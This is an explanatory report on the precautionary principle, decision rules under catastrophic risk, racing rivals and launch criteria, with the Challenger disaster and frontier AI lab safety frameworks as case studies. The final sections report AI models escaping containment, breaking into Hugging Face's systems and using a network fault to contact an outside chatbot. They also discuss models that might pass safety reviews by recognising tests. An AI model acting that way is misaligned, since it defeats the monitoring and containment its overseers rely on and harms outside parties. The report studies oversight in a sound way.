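His third objection is that Peterson's precaution assumption compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear reactor and two ways to repair it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first method would kill the repair team in one scenario, which has a 10 percent chance, and the second would kill them in any of five scenarios, each with a 5 percent chance. Peterson's assumption favors the second method because 5 percent is less than 10 percent, even though that method's total risk is 25 percent.

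Peterson (2017) defended the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replying that it assumes nothing about what people know, only that they could rank the outcomes if they had more information. He also thought the reactor case was better described with the five scenarios merged into one.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, largely accepted the point about knowledge but asked why the merged description was better. The five scenarios might be explosions in five different devices, and Peterson had given no general rule for when to combine them. Boyer-Kassem also quoted Peterson's admission that the intuition behind the trade-off condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle". On his reading, the theorem shows only where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

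The reactor case shows a fault in Peterson's wording, but it doesn't remove the contradiction among the five launches, because each of them has only one kind of disaster. The objection to trade-offs does remove the contradiction, but whether it is a good reply depends on how many ordinary trade-offs a defender must then reject.

### Stefánsson's two results

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, weakens the trade-off condition, which makes the contradiction harder to avoid. Steel had objected that nobody can say exactly what would balance a catastrophe when evidence is described only as "strong" or "minimal" and outcomes only as "good" or "poor". Stefánsson therefore requires only that some benefit can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe. In the table, B may be better than A instead of exactly as good, and the contradiction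 still follows. The proof also does not assume dominance.

The weaker condition is compatible with many kinds of incomparable values. People may be unable to say whether a life with a little more freedom and a little less pleasure is better, worse or equally good, yet still prefer a life with vastly more pleasure and slightly less freedom. Stefánsson's example of an accepted trade-off is AI research, which most people endorse for benefits such as better medical diagnosis even when they know it may increase the risk of catastrophe. A defender can still reject all such trade-offs, but Stefánsson finds that view too implausible to deserve serious discussion.

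Stefánsson's other result concerns a different principle, which sets a fixed limit on the risk of catastrophe and favors options within the limit over options above it. This principle can be transitive, but people who also accept trade-offs below the limit can approve every part of a plan but reject the plan as a whole.

Suppose the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and ten chemicals each carry an independent 1 percent risk. A regulator who considers them one at a time may approve them all, although together they carry a risk of about 9.6 percent even if they do not interact. To avoid this conflict, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever propose. A running total would keep the risk within the limit, but it would favor whoever applied first. The first five chemicals would bring the total risk to 4.9 percent, and the regulator would then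 have to refuse a sixth even if it was far more useful.

Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenges the scope of these results using judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can consistently combine their members' opinions on related questions. Research in that field has a well-known finding that majority votes on related questions can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. Conflicts between separate and overall judgments are therefore not unique to precaution, and Stefánsson later agreed that many other decision rules can also produce them. This weakens the result as a criticism of precaution in particular, but a regulator who sets a fixed limit would still face the problem with the chemicals.

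### Putting catastrophe first

Steel and two other philosophers, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, have developed a version that openly rejects the trade-off condition. People choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and compare expected value only to break ties. In the standard example, they abandon the launch if it carries any risk of catastrophe and abandoning it is safe. In the gene drive example, they also refrain, because the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent if they refrain and 5 percent if they release the drive. The rule therefore avoids paralysis when both options are dangerous, and its rankings are transitive.

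Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, objects that under this model a trivial difference can decide the choice. Suppose that 10,000 patients in intensive care would count as a catastrophe. A government expects at most 9,999 if it avoids a lockdown during an epidemic, and judges that the economic benefit outweighs this harm. Then its least reliable adviser predicts 10,000. However small the chance that this adviser is right, no economic benefit can now justify avoiding the lockdown.

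Making the boundary of catastrophe vague doesn't solve this. People may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or find that the rule forbids every option. Stefánsson accepts for the sake of argument that this problem doesn't arise for human extinction, which either happens or doesn't. But even there, the rule forbids accepting a one-in-a-billion increase in risk for any benefit. Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly as an accurate description of how people reason about precaution in real cases. They also recommend it as a practical guide for people who can't determine probabilities and values precisely enough to calculate expected utility. People could use it this way for a poorly understood danger without believing that tiny risks always outweigh large benefits.

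### Stewart's extension

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) extends Peterson's theorem to values that people cannot compare, an extension Boyer-Kassem had doubted was possible. He assumes only that people can identify the acceptable options in any set. They need not be able to rank every pair of options or say which of any two events is more likely.

His version of the trade-off condition requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, where one is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe but still acceptable. Launches A and E would be such a pair for anyone willing to choose E. The precaution assumption rules E out, which immediately creates a contradiction. This supports Boyer-Kassem's view that precaution and trade-offs conflict directly, but it also shows that appealing to incomparable values doesn't remove the conflict. A defender must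 deny that any such pair exists.

Stewart also extends Peterson's other theorem, which uses a simpler form of precaution. Suppose one launch has a 4 percent chance of killing a million people and a 1 percent chance of killing a billion, while another has these probabilities reversed. Each has a 5 percent chance of a fatal outcome, so under the simpler principle they are equally acceptable. But people should clearly choose the launch that is less likely to kill a billion. A defender of precaution can easily avoid this result by denying that equal chances of a fatal outcome make two acts equally acceptable, and Stewart acknowledges that some may want to.

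As an alternative, Stewart considers a rule that weighs trade-offs before applying precaution. The decision-maker first keeps every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability they consider reasonable. Among those, they choose the option with the highest minimum expected utility, as in the Gilboa-Schmeidler rule.

If the risk is between 1 and 20 percent, launching is better than abandoning at the low end and worse at the high end, so both options pass the first stage. The lowest expected value is −12 for launching and 0 for abandoning, so people should abandon the launch. If they can wait until they know whether it is safe, holding is best across the whole range, so it is the only option that passes. If the risk is between 1 and 8 percent and they cannot wait, only launching passes. Precaution therefore affects the decision only when the evidence leaves more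 than one option, and its strongest supporters may think this role is too small.

### A rule for beliefs, procedure or argument

The impossibility theorems apply only to principles that choose between acts. Some philosophers instead treat precaution as a rule about evidence, which gives signs of danger more weight than signs of safety. Hans Jonas called a similar idea a "heuristic of fear". Critics reply that such a rule would distort people's beliefs and slow scientific progress. Defenders answer that it should apply only to regulators, who aim to prevent harm, and not to scientists, who aim to find the truth.

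Such a rule makes it easy to count the same concern twice. In the standard example, launching is worth 4.5 at an estimated risk of 5 percent. Someone who doubles the estimate to 10 percent out of caution gets −1 and abandons the launch. If they had already given the loss extra weight because it is catastrophic, they have adjusted for the same danger twice.

Other precautionary principles set requirements for how people decide. Steel's meta-principle does this in part, as does the Wingspread Statement's requirement for an open process that examines every alternative. A developer could meet that requirement by publishing its evidence, hearing from the people at risk and comparing a launch with a hold, and would still be free to choose either.

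Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar propose a standard form of argument for anyone who appeals to precaution. They accept that a good decision need not be cautious, since people sometimes have good reasons to put gains before safety, as heroes do. In their view, a risk is extraordinary when someone imposes it on people who have not consented. They cite Petrenko and McArthur, who argue that a person may choose to play Russian roulette but may not play it on someone else, however small the chance of death.

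They call their principle political rather than moral because societies want to avoid such risks while also pursuing other goals. An appeal to precaution creates an obligation that a competing obligation can override. They apply the principle to limits on travel within Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic and to the discharge of nuclear waste into the Irish Sea.

Someone making this kind of argument about the gene drive would point to the people who never agreed to live with the altered mosquitoes. Opponents of the argument could reply that people exposed to malaria never agreed to a delay either. The two sides would then have to compare the harms and decide whose consent matters, a question that a calculation of expected value leaves out.

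## When several parties can each launch

The rules so far assume that one party decides whether to launch. Often several parties could launch, so holding back works only if they all do it. For example, several laboratories may be able to release the same gene drive, and several companies may be able to publish similar model weights. Such a group can launch too readily even when every member wants only what is best for everyone.

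### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers parties who share the same goal but estimate the value of a launch independently, each with some error. If any of them can launch alone, the party with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the launch happens. As the number of parties grows, the highest estimate tends to rise further above the true value, even though the average tends to become more accurate.

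Let *V* be the true value of the launch, *N* the number of parties, and *F*(*d*) the probability that a party's error is at most *d*. A party mistakes a harmful launch for a beneficial one if its error is greater than −*V*. The probability that at least one party does so is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single party then has a 16 percent chance of launching. The chance that at least one party launches is 58 percent with five parties and 82 percent with ten.

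The curse can also make a good safety test harmful. In the standard example with a 20 percent risk, the imperfect test was worth 3.2 to a single decision-maker. If two parties each run the test independently, and each launches if its own result is a pass, the expected value falls to 0.7. With three parties it falls to −1.8, so it would be better if none of them could launch.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

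### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is to share evidence. If the five parties average their estimates, the probability of the harmful launch falls from 58 percent to about 1 percent. A majority vote lowers it to 3 percent. But sharing evidence can be slow, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to spread.

Parties who can't communicate can each require a higher estimated value before launching. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and the average launch is worth zero. The best threshold is 0 for one party, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four parties launch a project worth −1 about 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent with a threshold of 0.

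The threshold is higher because a party's decision matters only if nobody else launches. Suppose two parties run the imperfect test and the first gets a pass. If the second would launch after a pass, the first party's decision matters only if the second party's test failed. One pass and one failure together raise the risk from 20 to 31 percent, so the first party should not launch.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, extends this reasoning. If every party holds regardless of its own evidence, holding reveals nothing about that evidence, and each party again has reason to act on its own. The consistent solution is to act on favorable evidence only some of the time. Suppose 15 scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper, each is right 75 percent of the time, and each is equally worried about publishing a harmful paper and withholding a beneficial one.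 Each should then act on a favorable judgment about 15 percent of the time. They would publish a harmful paper 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they always acted on favorable judgments, but would fail to publish a beneficial one 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

People can also defer to a law, a custom or a new procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

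Who gets to vote also matters. If only the parties able to launch can vote, the vote leaves out those who never developed the ability because they thought the project too dangerous. It also leaves out most of the people the launch would affect.

But deference can entrench inaction. Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn example, also leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also accept that more conformity would make things worse in a group that is already too cautious.

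Requiring everyone to agree produces the opposite error. If five parties can each veto a launch with a true value of +1, at least one will wrongly veto it 58 percent of the time.

### Choosing the best-looking project

One decision-maker with many projects can make a similar mistake, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average, even though no single estimate is biased. In a 2007 correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options get further apart.

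Suppose a developer has ten designs, each with a true risk of 10 percent, and estimates each risk with a standard error of three percentage points. The lowest estimate will be about 5.4 percent on average. Launching that design then appears to be worth 4.1, but it is really worth −1. The developer can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the typical risk of such designs, or by testing the chosen design again and judging it on the new evidence alone.

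### Preemption

Rivals care about who launches as well as whether the launch is safe. Because another party may launch first, the option to wait is worth less to them. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed how this threat affects timing.

Suppose two companies can act once a month. Launching first is worth −2 units today and 1 unit more with each month of preparation, up to 10 after a year. The company that launches second gets 2. A company without a rival would wait the full year. But if one company plans to launch in month 12, the other does better by launching in month 11, which gets it 9 units instead of 2. The first company then prefers month 10, and so on back to month 4, when launching first is worth only 2. Because each company tries to avoid being second, the leader gets 8 units less than it would without a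 rival, and no more than the follower.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both companies can wait if the gain from going first is small enough. If launching together after a year were worth 9.5 to each, neither would launch a month early for 9.

A catastrophe that harms everyone changes the problem, because a company that waits can still suffer from its rival's launch. Suppose two companies have the same design, with the payoffs of the standard example. A company that launches alone gains 10 if the design is safe, and its rival gets nothing. If both launch now, they split the 10. If both wait, they learn whether it is safe and, if so, split the remaining 9. A disaster costs each company 100, whoever launches. These are the expected values:

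| | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4.3 each | 4.05 each |
| Only one launches | 4.5 for the launcher, −5 for the other | −1 for the launcher, −10 for the other |
| Both launch | −0.25 each | −5.5 each |

At a risk of 5 percent, each company does better by launching, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and get −0.25 each, although each would have got 4.3 if both had waited. At 10 percent, a company prefers to wait if it expects its rival to wait, but still prefers to launch if it expects its rival to launch. Waiting becomes the better response to a rival that waits at a risk of about 5.2 percent.

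*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* focuses on the case where the rival will launch. The expected loss from disaster is then the same whether or not the company also launches, so it doesn't affect the choice. At a 10 percent risk, launching is 4.5 units better than waiting, and would be even if the loss were a million. But a larger loss does deter a company that expects its rival to wait. Doubling the loss to 200 lowers the minimum risk at which both can agree to wait, from 5.2 percent to 2.7 percent.

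Competition can also make companies wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company may delay so it can learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself.

### Skimping on safety

In the preemption example, rivals choose only when to launch. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models rivals who choose how much safety to give up for speed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its chosen level of safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

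Information about rivals can also increase the danger. Suppose there are two teams, each with a capability between 0 and 1, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team will cut its safety as far as necessary to win, since even a small chance of a safe victory is better than losing. The stronger team can be sure of winning only by lowering its own safety to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80 percent risk. The average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67 percent.

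Sharing information is less dangerous when teams do not regard a rival's safe success as a disaster. Knowing whether a rival has stopped also has a different effect from knowing how strong it is.

### Stopping a race

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that advance a technology at the same speed, where each can stop for good at any time. Only advancing the technology creates danger, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. When the companies are level, each wants to continue, even if its rival stops, as long as the proportional growth in its profits from advancing exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if profits would grow by 20 percent a year, each company wants to continue until the hazard rate reaches 20 percent a year.

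If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues past that point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. Competing companies can still take the technology further than a monopolist would, but they do not race endlessly.

Slow detection can remove this limit. The first company to stop falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its plan alone. Such delays are plausible for AI because companies often keep their most capable models private at first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in its model.

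Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company may face an irrational rival that will never stop. Faster detection can make stopping harder in this case, because each company is tempted to continue until it sees the other stop. In one numerical example, a race would end in disaster after a year on average, and each company thinks there is only a one-in-12 chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes more than about 28 months on average, rational companies can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they race until disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, they can stop, because the risk of stopping first is then small enough to accept. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore cause a race that a larger improvement would prevent.

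Some company leaders describe their position as this kind of coordination problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if all their competitors joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to copy their rival's previous choice between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option less often when the risk to themselves was highest. This fits the idea that a private loss deters people more reliably than a shared one, though a laboratory game is weak evidence of how companies or governments would behave.

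### How far rivals follow one party's restraint

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have the same effect.

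When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down only a little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) returns to the 18-month scenario with three companies and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If all three followed a rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4 percent. If only one follows the rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. Because Gan sets the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, the model cannot show whether real companies would race that fast.

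In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

### "If we hold, someone worse will launch"

People often defend a risky launch by saying that someone less careful would otherwise go first. Whether this argument holds depends on how risky each party's launch would be, how likely the rival is to launch while they wait, how likely launching first is to stop the rival, and how valuable waiting would be if nobody else launched.

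Let *p* be the risk of one's own launch, *s* the risk of the rival's, *q* the chance that the rival launches during a hold, and *W* the value of waiting if it doesn't. If launching first would certainly stop the rival, it is better for everyone when

*G* − *p* × (*G* + *L*) > *q* × [*G* − *s* × (*G* + *L*)] + (1 − *q*) × *W*

In the standard example, suppose one's own launch has a 10 percent risk and the rival's has 20 percent, so the two launches are worth −1 and −12. If the only alternative to launching is to abandon the project, *W* is 0 and launching is justified when the rival is more than 8.3 percent likely to launch. If a hold would reveal whether one's own system is safe, *W* is 8.1 and the threshold rises to 45 percent.

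Launching first must also have a good chance of stopping the rival. Suppose the rival is certain to launch during a hold. If it also launches after one's own launch, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 28 percent. If the gain of 10 comes only when both launches are safe, the expected value is −20.8, compared with −12 if the rival launches alone. Going first is therefore justified only if it has at least a 44 percent chance of stopping the rival. Going first could even help the rival. An article in Lawfare argues that racing ahead in AI often speeds competitors up, because they quickly copy and reverse-engineer advances.

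A company's own interests can make the argument look stronger than it is. If the rival would certainly launch and take the whole gain, launching in its place improves the company's expected payoff by 19 units. Of these, 10 come from the lower risk of disaster, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the "saviour premium". The other 9 are the company's expected gain, but 8 of them would otherwise have gone to the rival, so society as a whole gains only 11.

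The saviour premium depends on the company being safer than its rival, but each may believe that it is the safer one. Suppose each puts its own risk at 10 percent and the other's at 20 percent. If they give both sets of estimates equal weight, each launch has a 15 percent risk and is worth −6.5. A company then gains nothing by replacing its rival's launch with its own, and holding is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will hold too.

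Holding can also change the chance that the rival launches. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes the rival's launch as given, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that sees a company stop may stop too. Anyone using the replacement argument therefore needs evidence of what the rival would do after seeing a hold, not just of what it is doing during a race.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this decision in 1939, after realizing that uranium could produce a chain reaction. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, Rotblat at first planned to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding he had overestimated the German threat.

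## Who must prove safety, and launch criteria fixed in advance

When people disagree about whether a launch is safe, the burden of proof determines which side has to make its case. If the burden falls on those who want to launch, as the Wingspread Statement recommends, they must wait until they have shown that the launch is safe enough. If it falls on the objectors, the launch goes ahead unless they can show that it is too dangerous.

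### Two errors and a default

In the standard example, launching something unsafe loses 100 units and giving up something safe forgoes 10, so the first error is ten times as bad. The launch should therefore go ahead only if the probability of safety is above 10/11, or 90.9 percent. Criminal courts face a similar choice. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio means a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above the same threshold.

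That figure is the standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be. If everyone agrees on a single probability, it doesn't matter who has the burden of proof, because asking supporters to show that the risk is below 9.1 percent has the same effect as asking opponents to show that it is above 9.1 percent. But if the evidence shows only that the risk is between 1 and 20 percent, neither side can make its case, and the side with the burden of proof loses.

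Suppose that tests give a clear and correct verdict on 40 percent of proposed launches and say nothing about the rest. Of 1,000 launches with a prior risk of 20 percent, 600 remain unresolved, and 120 of those are unsafe. These are the total values of the two defaults, with the results for a prior risk of 5 percent alongside:

| If the tests are inconclusive | Prior risk 20% | Prior risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
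| Launch | −4,000 | 6,500 |
| Abandon | 3,200 | 3,800 |

The better default therefore depends on how dangerous such launches usually are. It also depends on how long a delay would last, because launching at once needs stronger proof of safety when a short delay could settle the question.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. A developer that can launch without proof has less reason to pay for tests, and outsiders often can't run them. In the US, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but under a 1994 law the Food and Drug Administration generally has to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before banning it. The agency proposed limits on supplements containing the stimulant ephedra in 1997 but did not ban them until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The drawback of the drug rule is that patients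 go without good drugs while companies gather evidence.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and forecasters expected unusual cold, which makes rubber stiffer and slower to close a gap. The engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. No shuttle had flown with colder O-rings, and the worst leak of hot gas past a seal had occurred on the flight at 53°F.

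NASA managers challenged this advice. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the connection with cold looked weak. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected to setting a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of normal practice.

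They couldn't prove that, and nobody could prove that the seals would work at more than 20 degrees below the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. With the burden of proof on the objectors, the launch went ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. There were seven of these, spread between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears only when the 16 undamaged flights are included:

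| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 66°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be 1 in 253. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen by looking at the data, but it is still a strong warning.

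Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 flights to estimate the danger. In their basic model, each of the six main O-rings in these joints has a probability *q* of damage at a temperature of *t* degrees Fahrenheit, where

ln[*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] = 5.085 − 0.1156 × *t*

At 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, *q* is 82 percent, so about five of the six rings would suffer damage. At 60°F it is 14 percent, or less than one ring on average. Most damage did not destroy a shuttle, so they also estimated the chances of the further failures needed to destroy one. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, and at about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

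The first figure is uncertain, because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight and the later steps rest on few cases. But the flights it is based on all took place before the launch. With the standard example's payoffs, launching at a 13 percent risk is worth −4.3, while waiting for a 2 percent risk is worth 6.8, even after the delay loses a tenth of the gain.

### How damage became normal

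In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, but that over several years they and the engineers had come to regard O-ring damage as normal. Vaughan rejects the common view that the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

The designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found erosion on one after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and accepted the risk. Later flights brought deeper erosion and gas leaks, and each time the engineers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

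Each safe return was weak evidence for the earlier judgments, though it seemed to confirm them. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster show only that the risk per flight was below about 12 percent, with 95 percent confidence. They show even less about a flight in much colder weather.

NASA also had a formal safeguard, a launch constraint that Mulloy placed on the booster joints in 1985. It should have stopped flights until engineers dealt with the problem, but he waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. If Vaughan is right, following procedure more strictly would not have been enough, because the procedures let people redefine acceptable damage one flight at a time.

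### Why people fix criteria before the results arrive

A launch criterion specifies which results permit a launch and which stop it. Gan's risk ceiling is one example. If people choose the criterion after seeing the results, those who want to launch can find a reason to discount each bad result, and each reason may look sensible by itself.

Suppose a developer blames the test whenever its system fails and tests again, up to three times in total, launching after the first pass. With the imperfect test used earlier, an unsafe system then has a 49 percent chance of passing, instead of 20 percent with a single attempt. At a prior risk of 20 percent, the risk after an eventual pass is 10.9 percent, too high to launch. The value of testing falls from 3.2 to −1.8, the same as when three parties each test the system and any of them can launch. A criterion fixed in advance would state how many tests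 to run and require that all of them count.

Medical trials offer some evidence that such commitments matter. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit. Other changes, such as better existing treatments, may explain part of the fall.

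Criteria fixed in advance can also be wrong. The shuttle's launch criteria set no minimum temperature for the booster joints. Or suppose people agree to launch whenever the risk is below 9.1 percent, then discover that the possible loss is 1,000 units instead of 100. If they follow the rule when the risk is 5 percent, they launch with an expected value of −40.5 units. If the rule had instead assumed a loss of 1,000 units and the real loss were 100, it would block a launch with an expected value of 4.5 units at the same risk.

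People therefore need a way to revise criteria, but a change made after a bad result is hard to tell apart from an excuse. In the standard example, tightening a criterion by mistake forgoes at most 10 units and usually just delays the launch, while loosening one by mistake can lose 100. This favors letting people tighten a criterion at any time, but applying a looser one only to later systems, and only after someone who gains nothing from the launch approves it. On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy instead objected to a stricter criterion because it was proposed so late.

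AI companies set many of their own criteria. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards. But the framework sets no numerical limit for "sufficiently", and the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

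Anthropic has revised its criteria too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says the third version of the company's scaling policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when rivals would continue anyway, but a promise that a company can withdraw gives outsiders little protection when keeping it would hurt the company.

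### OpenAI's staged reviews

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to make developers explain why a system is safe, rather than leaving critics to find a danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposed that none of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and reward, should continue without structured safety documents. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

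In July, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response in August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts from its monitoring system is false, they should now pause the activity by default.

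That default depends on people acting quickly. On 20 September, an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it 3 minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was in the most serious class, they missed the 30-minute limit. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

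In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's development into three stages. During research, the model stays in an isolated environment, and the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Staff then use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's code, so its alignment matters more. Finally, the company releases it to customers. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence doesn't meet the standard, the company may halt training or withhold the release.

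The burden of proof is therefore on the developers, and a model stays at its current stage while a question remains open. The stages also let OpenAI observe how a model behaves when its own staff use it, before releasing it. But the company sets the standard, supplies the evidence and judges the result. The Safety Advisory Group may check a decision, and a board committee oversees the process, but both belong to the organisation that wants to launch. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also pass the reviews without being safe.

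At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all developers of the most advanced AI show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass it. Without a standard of proof, rival companies could all accept the burden of proving safety and still disagree about whether any of them had met it.

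### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic makes its case publicly in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which sets out a chain of claims about misalignment. The claims include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from other kinds of misalignment. The report rated the overall risk "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

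METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

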